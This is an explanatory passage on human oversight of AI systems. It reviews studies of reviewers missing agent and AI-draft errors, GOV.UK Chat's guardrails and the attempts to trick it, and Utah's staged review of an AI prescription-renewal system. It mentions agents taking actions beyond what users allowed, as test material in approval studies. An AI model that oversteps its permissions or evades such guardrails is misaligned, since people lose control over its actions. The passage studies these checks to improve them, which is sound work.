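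The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. A flowchart of its steps worked worst, with participants recognising 39% of wrong answers. A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions worked best, at 65%. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the steps, which can look sensible even when they contain a wrong price. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

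The last study compared the original screen with a full interface that included the checklist and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original screen | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

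The accuracy gain amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new interface also made people more confident in the errors they missed, perhaps because it displayed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met. These are rough estimates because there were only 12 participants. But an organisation that judged the interface by people's speed and confidence would have considered it a success.

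*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt sure of their work but missed defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Yan's study tested two alternatives to having users approve each action. In the first, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. This saved participants effort, but it didn't make them stricter. Although overstepping actions now made up 70% of the prompts, participants blocked only 53.9% of those actions, no better than the group that saw every action.

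In the second group, 35 participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that overstepped. For 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the actions that overstepped. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. A shop that sends all goodwill payments to an employee for approval sets no limit on them unless she also has a rule for refusing them.

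One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, having people commit to their own answer first, has shown more promise. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led to 110 corrections and 23 new mistakes.

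When a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and harder questions may have both produced misleading sources and made doctors less certain. Still, the finding matters for any representative that answers from a collection. For example, the shop's wrong answer about the silver studs would have looked well supported to an employee who checked its link.

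### Letters, refunds and medical decisions

A shop employee who approves refunds should have some advantages over a developer who approves an agent's actions. She may see 30 cases a day instead of 30 prompts an hour. She reads plain English and knows the returns policy, and approving refunds is her job, whereas approval prompts interrupt the developer's work. But the developer usually knows what he asked the agent to do, while the employee never spoke to the customer and depends on what the screen displays.

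The experiment closest to a representative's work involved replies to patients. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each error adequately. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

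| Reviewers | What they checked | Bad cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | A coding agent's commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| 27 radiologists | Suggested mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| 20 primary care doctors | Draft replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 25% to 35%, by error |
| 12 technology staff | A web agent's answers | 4 of 8 | 54% |
| 34 members of the public | An assistant's everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

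The rows measure different tasks, so their order is weak evidence of who makes the best reviewer. But the low rates are not limited to coding. The doctors were experts on the subject and worked in ordinary language, and they still missed most of the errors.

All of these are simulations, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most evidence on oversight comes from artificial checking tasks. In real clinics, staff seem far less willing to accept drafts than the coding figures would suggest. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages sent by 100 Dutch clinicians. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, and kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*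 (2025), although the total number of drafts includes replies to the many messages that nobody answered. Staff in both studies weren't rubber-stamping drafts, but neither study counted the errors that remained in the drafts they used. A clinician who rewrites most of the text also isn't saving the organisation much work.

Human checking can also work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common there, so the checkers expected to find them, and they could judge a transcript against what the speaker said. The same review notes that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. That is a problem for the shop, whose worst errors are omissions: the broken zip, the holiday extension and the exception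 for pierced jewellery. An approval screen that lists every exception in the policy and has the employee mark which ones apply would help with some of these, because she could check each exception against the case instead of having to notice that it was missing.

Some errors can't be seen in a single case, however well the screen presents it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, in 55% of cases. A loan officer who sees one rejected applicant can't tell that the system rejects women more often than men with the same income. Finding that out requires comparing the results of many decisions, so an organisation can't rely on the people who approve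 individual cases to catch discrimination.

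## What did the UK government find when it put its chatbot before the public?

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about taxes, benefits, driving licences and other government services, and no employee approves its answers before they go out. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs gov.uk, relies instead on a controlled collection of pages, automatic checks, and users who follow links to confirm the answers. GDS tested this arrangement on the public in stages before the full launch in May 2026, and has published a lot about the results.

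### From prototype to launch

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that colleagues first tried to make the system misbehave, then a dozen users tested it, and then GDS invited 1,000 more. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But when experts checked a sample of answers, the accuracy was below what GDS expects of gov.uk. The prototype sometimes invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It also failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process.

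For the next test, in November 2024, GDS linked to the chatbot from selected gov.uk pages for businesses (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Tax experts at HMRC, the tax authority, helped to score the answers. GDS's parent department, DSIT (2024), warned in a press release that the chatbot would probably still give some "inaccurate and erroneous results". A smaller pilot in the GOV.UK phone app followed in October 2025.

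On 26 March 2026, GDS opened the chatbot to everyone with the app without publicising it, to watch how people used it. GDS officially launched it on 14 May with *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

| Stage | Users | Questions | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited users, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | not published | GPT-3.5 |
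| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Quiet launch, March to May 2026 | over 7,800 | over 15,000 | Claude |

### What happens to a question

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so the first safeguard is the choice of pages it can search. According to DSIT's official record of the October 2025 version, software cut more than 700,000 gov.uk pages to about 100,000, mainly by removing types of document likely to contain personal data, along with some that don't suit a chatbot. By the launch, the collection had about 80,000 pages of guidance. When a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index so that the chatbot doesn't quote last year's rates.

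GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the team improved the search. Software splits each page at its headings and keeps the headings attached to each passage, so a paragraph of exceptions still includes the name of the benefit it applies to. After the search finds passages similar in meaning to the question, a second ranking gives more weight to some types of document. For example, current guidance can outrank an old announcement about the same scheme.

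The chatbot runs several checks before it answers. Ordinary code looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. A guardrail, which is a separate request to a language model, checks whether the user is trying to trick the system into misbehaving. A router, also a language model, sorts messages into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that gov.uk can answer, and picks a way to respond to each. The chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and it gives a partial answer if gov.uk covers only part of the question.

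A second guardrail checks the finished answer before the user sees it. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, it looks for things like personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. DSIT's record adds tone, language and any kind of advice. Neither list includes a missing exception among its examples.

GDS added this second guardrail in 2024, after colleagues attacked the system and exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the prompt. The decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares a separate model request for each rule, a single request covering all the rules, and a fine-tuned model. The team chose the single request because it was cheaper and faster, though it accepted that a long, complicated prompt is more likely to fail. It planned to watch the false alarm rate closely and considered some misses acceptable in a closed pilot,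 though misses are harder to accept in a national launch.

Staff get involved only after the user has received an answer. Automatic monitoring flags possible problems for staff, and content designers and subject experts read conversation logs to find faults. Under "human review" in its record, DSIT describes the user, who can see which pages the answer came from and is encouraged to check them. Under appeals, it states that the tool makes no decisions, so there is nothing to appeal.

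At first, staff could have approved every answer. The quiet launch drew about 300 questions a day, which would have taken 15 hours to review at three minutes each. But users would have waited minutes for an answer, or until morning if they asked at night, and the workload would have grown with every new user.

### What the pilots measured

In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automatic tools scored the answers, and counted one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published gov.uk content. Many of the answers scored as inaccurate were correct but covered only part of the question.

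This is a strict standard, and the other 10% shouldn't be read as pure invention. But a single pass mark treats all failures alike, so an answer that leaves out a helpful leaflet could count the same as one that costs somebody £3,000 in tax. GDS also changed the models, the search and the instructions between versions, so we can't tell from the rise which change helped most.

The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so GDS added clarifying questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, then of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. GDS reports that performance stayed at the same level during the quiet launch. At these rates, even if only half of the 15,000 questions were in scope, the chatbot would have given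 about 660 inaccurate answers in seven weeks.

Across the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and its guardrails stopped all of them. If these were a fair sample of future attempts, the true success rate would probably be below 0.6%. However, GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts. If it relied mostly on the guardrails' own alerts, it would have missed the cleverest ones, which are the most likely to succeed. According to DSIT's record, outside testers, including the government's AI Security Institute, found the system resilient but pointed out that nobody can guarantee it will stop every attempt.

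The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. When GDS simulated different speeds for 144 people, they were more satisfied with faster answers. Showing each answer as the model writes it would shorten the wait, and people liked this in tests, but GDS would first have to redesign some of its guardrails.

In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses GDS lists for the app pilot. With so few responses, the true figure for usefulness could be from about 59% to 84%. Satisfaction was almost the same as in 2023, even though GDS had made the answers more accurate since then. The surveys are too small and too different to show a trend, but they give no reason to treat satisfaction as a sign of accuracy. The benefit over existing tools seems modest, as DSIT describes the chatbot as faster and easier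 than browsing gov.uk but only comparable to the site's ordinary search.

### What outsiders found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried common tax questions on the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes a good answer to someone with £5,000 of bank interest who asked whether she needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

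In another answer, the chatbot wrongly told LITRG that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who buys a house to let for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 may owe tax on a gain of £100,000, despite receiving no money.

LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps with heating bills. The chatbot began with a confident no, which is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner who also earns £3,000 from a part-time job would have to repay it. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold and gave the right link.

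A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot several times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. At first it replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, she got a message that the response didn't meet the content guidelines, and rewording the question didn't help. The messages suggest that the router rejected the first attempts and that the second guardrail then blocked an answer the model had already written.

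GDS may not consider this a fault, since it built the chatbot not to give advice. But many people phrase a request for information as a request for advice, because they want to know what to do. The 88% answer rate also depends on which questions GDS classes as out of scope. If the inheritance tax question is one of them, the refusal doesn't lower the rate.

Which? also asked about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for registering. It didn't mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses, that mortgage interest isn't a simple deductible expense, or that new digital reporting rules had started in April. It gave a detailed answer when the writer asked directly about the digital rules, so it had that information but didn't include it in its first answer.

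LITRG thought accuracy on its questions was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was small and covered only tax. Neither organisation picked its questions at random, so their tests can't disprove GDS's figure. They do show what some inaccurate answers look like to users. Tax was also among the subjects users asked about most after the quiet launch. GDS could settle much of the doubt by publishing accuracy for each topic.

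### How correct pages produce a misleading answer

The rental answer misleads by omission. Suppose a landlord has £8,000 in rent and £3,000 in allowable expenses. If she reads only that the first £1,000 is tax-free, which is true, she may deduct both the £1,000 and her expenses, and declare £4,000 instead of £5,000. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that an answer can rest on authoritative information and still be unsafe to act on, because a missing exception or threshold changes what the rule means.

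In the heating payment case, the missing fact was about the pensioner's own circumstances, so no search of gov.uk could have found it. She mentioned her pension because she thought it was what mattered. A helpline adviser would probably have asked whether she had any other income. The chatbot can ask clarifying questions, but GDS introduced them for ambiguous queries, and hers looks perfectly clear.

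The order of the answer made things worse, because someone who reads "No" first may stop before the sentence about the threshold. "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" is hardly any longer and gives the condition immediately.

The collection also limits the answers. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* notes that it contains gov.uk's general guidance but not HMRC's manuals. The manuals set out the tax rules in much more detail. Leaving them out probably makes the answers easier to understand, but where the general guidance simplifies a rule, the chatbot can only repeat the simplified version. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) tells departments that the chatbot can only be as good as the pages they publish.

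GDS does measure these problems. Its six criteria for judging a new version include groundedness, meaning that the answer sticks to the retrieved pages, and factual completeness. The rental answer could do well on groundedness and badly on completeness. The launch publicity's prominent claim that the chatbot draws only on official guidance concerns groundedness alone.

### Asking users to do the checking

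In the 2023 test, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the gov.uk name. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in GDS's research the following year, some users believed answers could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Some thought the answers couldn't be wrong at all because they came from gov.uk, and others were sure they would notice any mistake.

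Neither a short warning on the start page nor a whole page of warnings corrected these beliefs well enough. GDS then had the chatbot introduce itself in a series of timed messages, with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After this, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, but more than a fifth still didn't. The share who understood was much higher than before, although GDS had asked the question slightly differently in earlier tests.

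For the phone app, GDS condensed three of the introductory messages into one. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says this did not reduce clarity, but gives no new figure for how many users understand the risk. One of the app's three welcome screens reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources.

Ministers and press officers gave the public a different impression. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". Public Sector Network reports that Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was far more accurate than humans. To support the claim about accuracy, GDS would have to put the same questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff, and let the staff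 ask clarifying questions.

A user who understands the warning may still miss the error, because she usually knows less about the subject than the doctors who missed most of the faults in draft replies to patients. The links help if she opens the right page and reads all of it. GDS saw users follow them when they wanted more detail or reassurance, but someone who has just read a confident "No" may want neither. Omissions like the one about rental expenses are still the hardest errors to spot.

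GDS's summary of the pilots has figures for accuracy, speed and satisfaction, but none for how many wrong answers users caught. GDS could measure this fairly easily by planting a few errors in sessions like the web pilot's 99, in which people worked through five timed tasks. The researchers would need to correct the errors before participants left.

The user also bears most of the cost of a missed error. Which? says that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may also have to pay a penalty. HMRC may have to stand by its own incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and enforcing the law would be unfair enough to be an abuse of power. Because the app keeps telling users to check its answers, Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to succeed, so the warnings protect the government even when users ignore them.

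### From answers to actions

In August 2026, GDS's next priority was to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question. It also planned to start testing the chatbot on the gov.uk website later in the year. Some pilot users had wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal details, which the chatbot couldn't arrange, so GDS is working on a way to hand users over to staff in the right department. Those staff could then look up the income of the pensioner with the part-time job.

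GDS is also exploring simple transactions that the chatbot could carry out for people, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI. Links to guidance under an answer would then be a much weaker safeguard. A user can read the guidance before she acts on an answer, but if the chatbot submits a form for her, she needs to see and approve the exact contents first.

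## How much human review is enough before a representative acts alone?

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has offered people in Utah an AI representative, a chatbot that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. A patient answers the chatbot's questions and, if nothing looks wrong, it prepares a renewal for her pharmacy. In the first stage of the pilot, a doctor must approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The plan is to remove this step later, so somebody has to decide how much good work under supervision is enough to let the chatbot act alone.

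American law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test something new. It signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic in October 2025, which can be extended once by up to 12 months.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

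1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. Software matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
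4. The system either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

Some limits apply at every stage. The system may renew only the 192 drugs on a permitted list, which includes blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may supply 30, 60 or 90 days' worth. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Patients must see a clinician after a set number of renewals, and they can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who knows the renewal came from an AI system, can refer it back.

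The doctors' reviews exist to test how well the system judges whether a listed drug still suits the patient.

### Three stages of review

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

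Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, but the contract specifies only the first 250 patients overall. The permitted drugs fall into nine classes, so reviewing 250 decisions in each would have meant 2,250 reviews. One class contains five drugs that prevent blood clots. If every patient made one request and all the drugs were requested equally often, those five would account for only six or seven of the first 250 requests.

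The contract requires a review of every case in stage two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The state can amend the plan in writing. If it has agreed to a sample, doctors will review the cases of about 100 of the next 1,000 patients.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as the share of requests the system approves and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no score the system has to reach. Officials later wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" before stage two, again without a figure. The state therefore has to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

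### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after the system was live, although the contract provided for sharing the performance results with the state medical board. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep getting refills without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

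The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and he often finds that a patient's health has changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board was welcome to review the data. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

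This reply deals well with stage one. But the board's concern applies mostly to the later stages, when a patient may have taken her pills for days before a doctor looks at the case, if one ever does.

The state took the medical argument more seriously two weeks later, when a memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared Surescripts with a full medical record. Surescripts mainly records which drugs pharmacies have supplied. It doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital notes, so a drug that a hospital stopped last month may still look current. The office accepted that the missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers.

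The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill without asking a doctor. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they would find a strict records requirement hardest to meet. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

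The office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. It wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, taken off the list, and the state has since removed it. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also need up-to-date laboratory results and a doctor's appointment after about 90 days. The office had defended the original list partly by saying that it left out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but its proposals suggest that the list was less cautious than this defense implied.

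### Results from the first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28%. Doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

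For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the doctors were right, 258 requests needed a closer look and the system would have let 65 of them through, a miss rate of 25%. This sounds much worse than 91% agreement, although both figures come from the same data. The false alarm rate is 87 out of 742, or 12%. A miss means that a doctor wanted to know more, and many of these patients would probably have come to no harm.

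When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the system. The state also reported that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals the system recommended. By that measure, the misses fall from 65 to about 22, and the miss rate falls to 10%.

But second opinions on disputed cases can only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that both the system and the first doctor approved, and questioned 5% of them, they would have added another 33 doubtful cases. A fair estimate needs second opinions on a random sample of all cases.

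*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable". In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently.

The published results give percentages but not the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and reports that the pilot was still in stage one after seven months, which would be about August. If the state kept to the contract, the five-month results come from at most 250 patients, though some of them renewed several prescriptions. The 65 doubtful renewals in the table would be about 16 real cases if there were 250 requests.

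The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors. The state had started an independent review by August, but no findings were available. In October, Stevens reported that the state was adding outside evaluators as it launched further pilots (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the cases in which doctors and the system disagreed, and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the system would be safe acting alone, because a doctor was there to stop bad renewals.

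### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose the system recommends 1,000 renewals, and 100 of them should not go out. Doctors who study every case notice 80 of the 100, so they agree with the system 92% of the time. Doctors who skim notice only 20, so they agree 98% of the time. Judged by agreement rate alone, the system would appear to perform better with the careless doctors.

Utah's reviewers see a renewal after the system has already recommended it, which exposes them to automation bias. These doctors also work for the company that wants to reach the next stage, so they have little to gain from holding up the pilot. This doesn't mean that they were dishonest or careless, and they did question 9% of the recommendations.

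Like the shop's employee with her summary, the doctor depends on the information the system collected. Suppose a patient has developed kidney disease but doesn't mention it, and the chatbot's questions don't reveal it. The system recommends the renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and agrees, and the case counts as a success. A second doctor with the same file would probably agree too.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. Agreement between doctors is a better benchmark than 100% agreement, since doctors often differ over how much information they need. But matching that benchmark doesn't show that the system makes the same kinds of mistakes as doctors. The rates of disagreement could be identical even if doctors disagreed about whether to wait for a routine blood test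 while the system occasionally missed a dangerous combination of drugs.

The state could get better evidence by having outside doctors decide some cases before they see the system's answer, with access to the patient's full record if she consents. It could also plant a few known errors in the review queue, as the shop can with refunds. Eventually it needs to know how many patients had side effects, went to hospital or ran out of medicine, compared with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Doctronic plans to publish peer-reviewed studies, but the state has scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later stages.

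### What a clean record can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. A system that makes a serious error in 1.2% of cases, or about one in 83, would therefore have about a 5% chance of getting through stage one without a serious error.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*.

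| Reviews without an error | Error rate could be as high as | Chance that an error occurring once in 1,000 cases would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Stage one is therefore long enough to reveal a system that often makes mistakes, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Stage two, with 1,000 patients, has a reasonable chance of finding that error if doctors review every case. If they review only 100, the chance falls to 10%.

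The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). The primary care doctors who checked draft replies to patients caught roughly 30% of the errors. If Utah's reviewers did no better, 250 reviews that found no errors would be compatible with an error rate as high as about 4%.

The rule also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. The first patients to try an AI service may be younger or healthier than those who follow, and a clean record on blood pressure pills is poor evidence about blood thinners. The rule is also inaccurate with only seven clean cases, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 35%.

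In stage three, errors will reach patients more often than they reach reviewers. If doctors review a random 10% of renewals, an average of ten errors of a given kind will occur for each one in the sample, or 20 if they review 5%. If the doctors notice only half of the errors they see, an average of 20 or 40 will occur for each one they notice. Random sampling is good for estimating how often the system goes wrong, but it protects few patients. The state could protect more patients by reviewing a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs.

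The number of reviews needed depends on how much harm an error can do. In the invented shop, a wrong refund costs £120 and a review costs £3. If the reviewer finds no errors in 250 refunds, and would have noticed any, the error rate is probably at most 1.2%, which puts the average loss at no more than £1.44 per refund. That is less than the cost of a review, so the shop can reasonably stop reviewing every refund.

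Suppose a serious prescribing error does $50,000 of harm and a doctor's review costs $5. If the reviewer catches every error, the reviews are worth their cost unless the error rate is below one in 10,000, and it would take 30,000 reviews with no errors found to establish that. As with other rare disasters, it makes more sense to keep the approval step or take the most dangerous drugs off the list.

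Another Utah pilot shows how far the review period can vary. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla Health has permission to use an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after release, and then check a weekly sample. Even if doctors found no errors in the first stage, an error rate of 3% would still be possible. But the system can prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, so most errors should do much less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner.

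### When to widen authority, and when to withdraw it

The Singapore Consensus report advises relaxing oversight as an agent proves reliable, but does not specify what counts as proof. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The contract instead cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable.

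It would be better for the state to set the pass mark before collecting the data. It would define a serious error, choose the highest error rate it could accept and work out how many reviews it needs. One sensible standard is how often doctors make the same errors when they renew prescriptions. To measure this, outside experts could judge a mixture of renewals by doctors and by the system without knowing which were which.

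The system could then gain authority over one group of drugs at a time. It might renew antihistamines on its own after a few hundred good decisions, while doctors continued to approve every renewal of a blood thinner. Starting with antihistamines would also free some of the doctors' time for harder cases.

The rule for withdrawing authority should be just as definite. Suppose the state accepts one serious error per 1,000 renewals. A system with exactly that error rate has a 22% chance of making at least one serious error in 250 reviews, so a single error could be bad luck. The chance of two or more is less than 3%, so a second error would be a good reason to restore the approval step. Even one error should prompt an immediate search for similar cases, because software can repeat the same mistake with many patients. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which should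 make such a search possible.

Any change to the system weakens the evidence from earlier reviews. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after the results showed unnecessary escalations. This would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 whom the system escalated unnecessarily. But the change would probably also lead it to approve requests from some of the 193 per 1,000 whom it was right to escalate, and readers couldn't tell from the published results how many.

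In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", where a supplier may be able to change an AI system significantly after an organisation adopts it, without the scrutiny the system received at the start. The Utah contract allows regular updates to the system and its safety settings, but doesn't require a new period of review after a change of model.

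Doctronic could meet such a requirement without starting over. It could run the new version on its stored cases and have doctors examine every case in which the recommendation changed. If the recommendation changed in 40 of 1,250 stored cases, the review would take a day or two. However, the new version may also ask patients different questions, and old transcripts can't show how they would have answered. The company should therefore return to approval before release for a while, with most of the reviews on the drugs that could do the most harm.

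## What changes when the representative speaks for a particular person?

If a shop's representative misstates the returns policy, any employee who knows the policy can correct it. A representative that speaks for a particular person must also meet a requirement of fidelity, which means its answers must be that person's own views as well as true and within the permitted limits. Suppose an MP's chatbot tells a constituent that the MP would vote for a new tram line. Her staff can check whether anybody has proposed the line and whether the chatbot may discuss transport, but only the MP can confirm how she would vote, and she can't do that until she has thought about it.

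### The AI version of Mark Sewards

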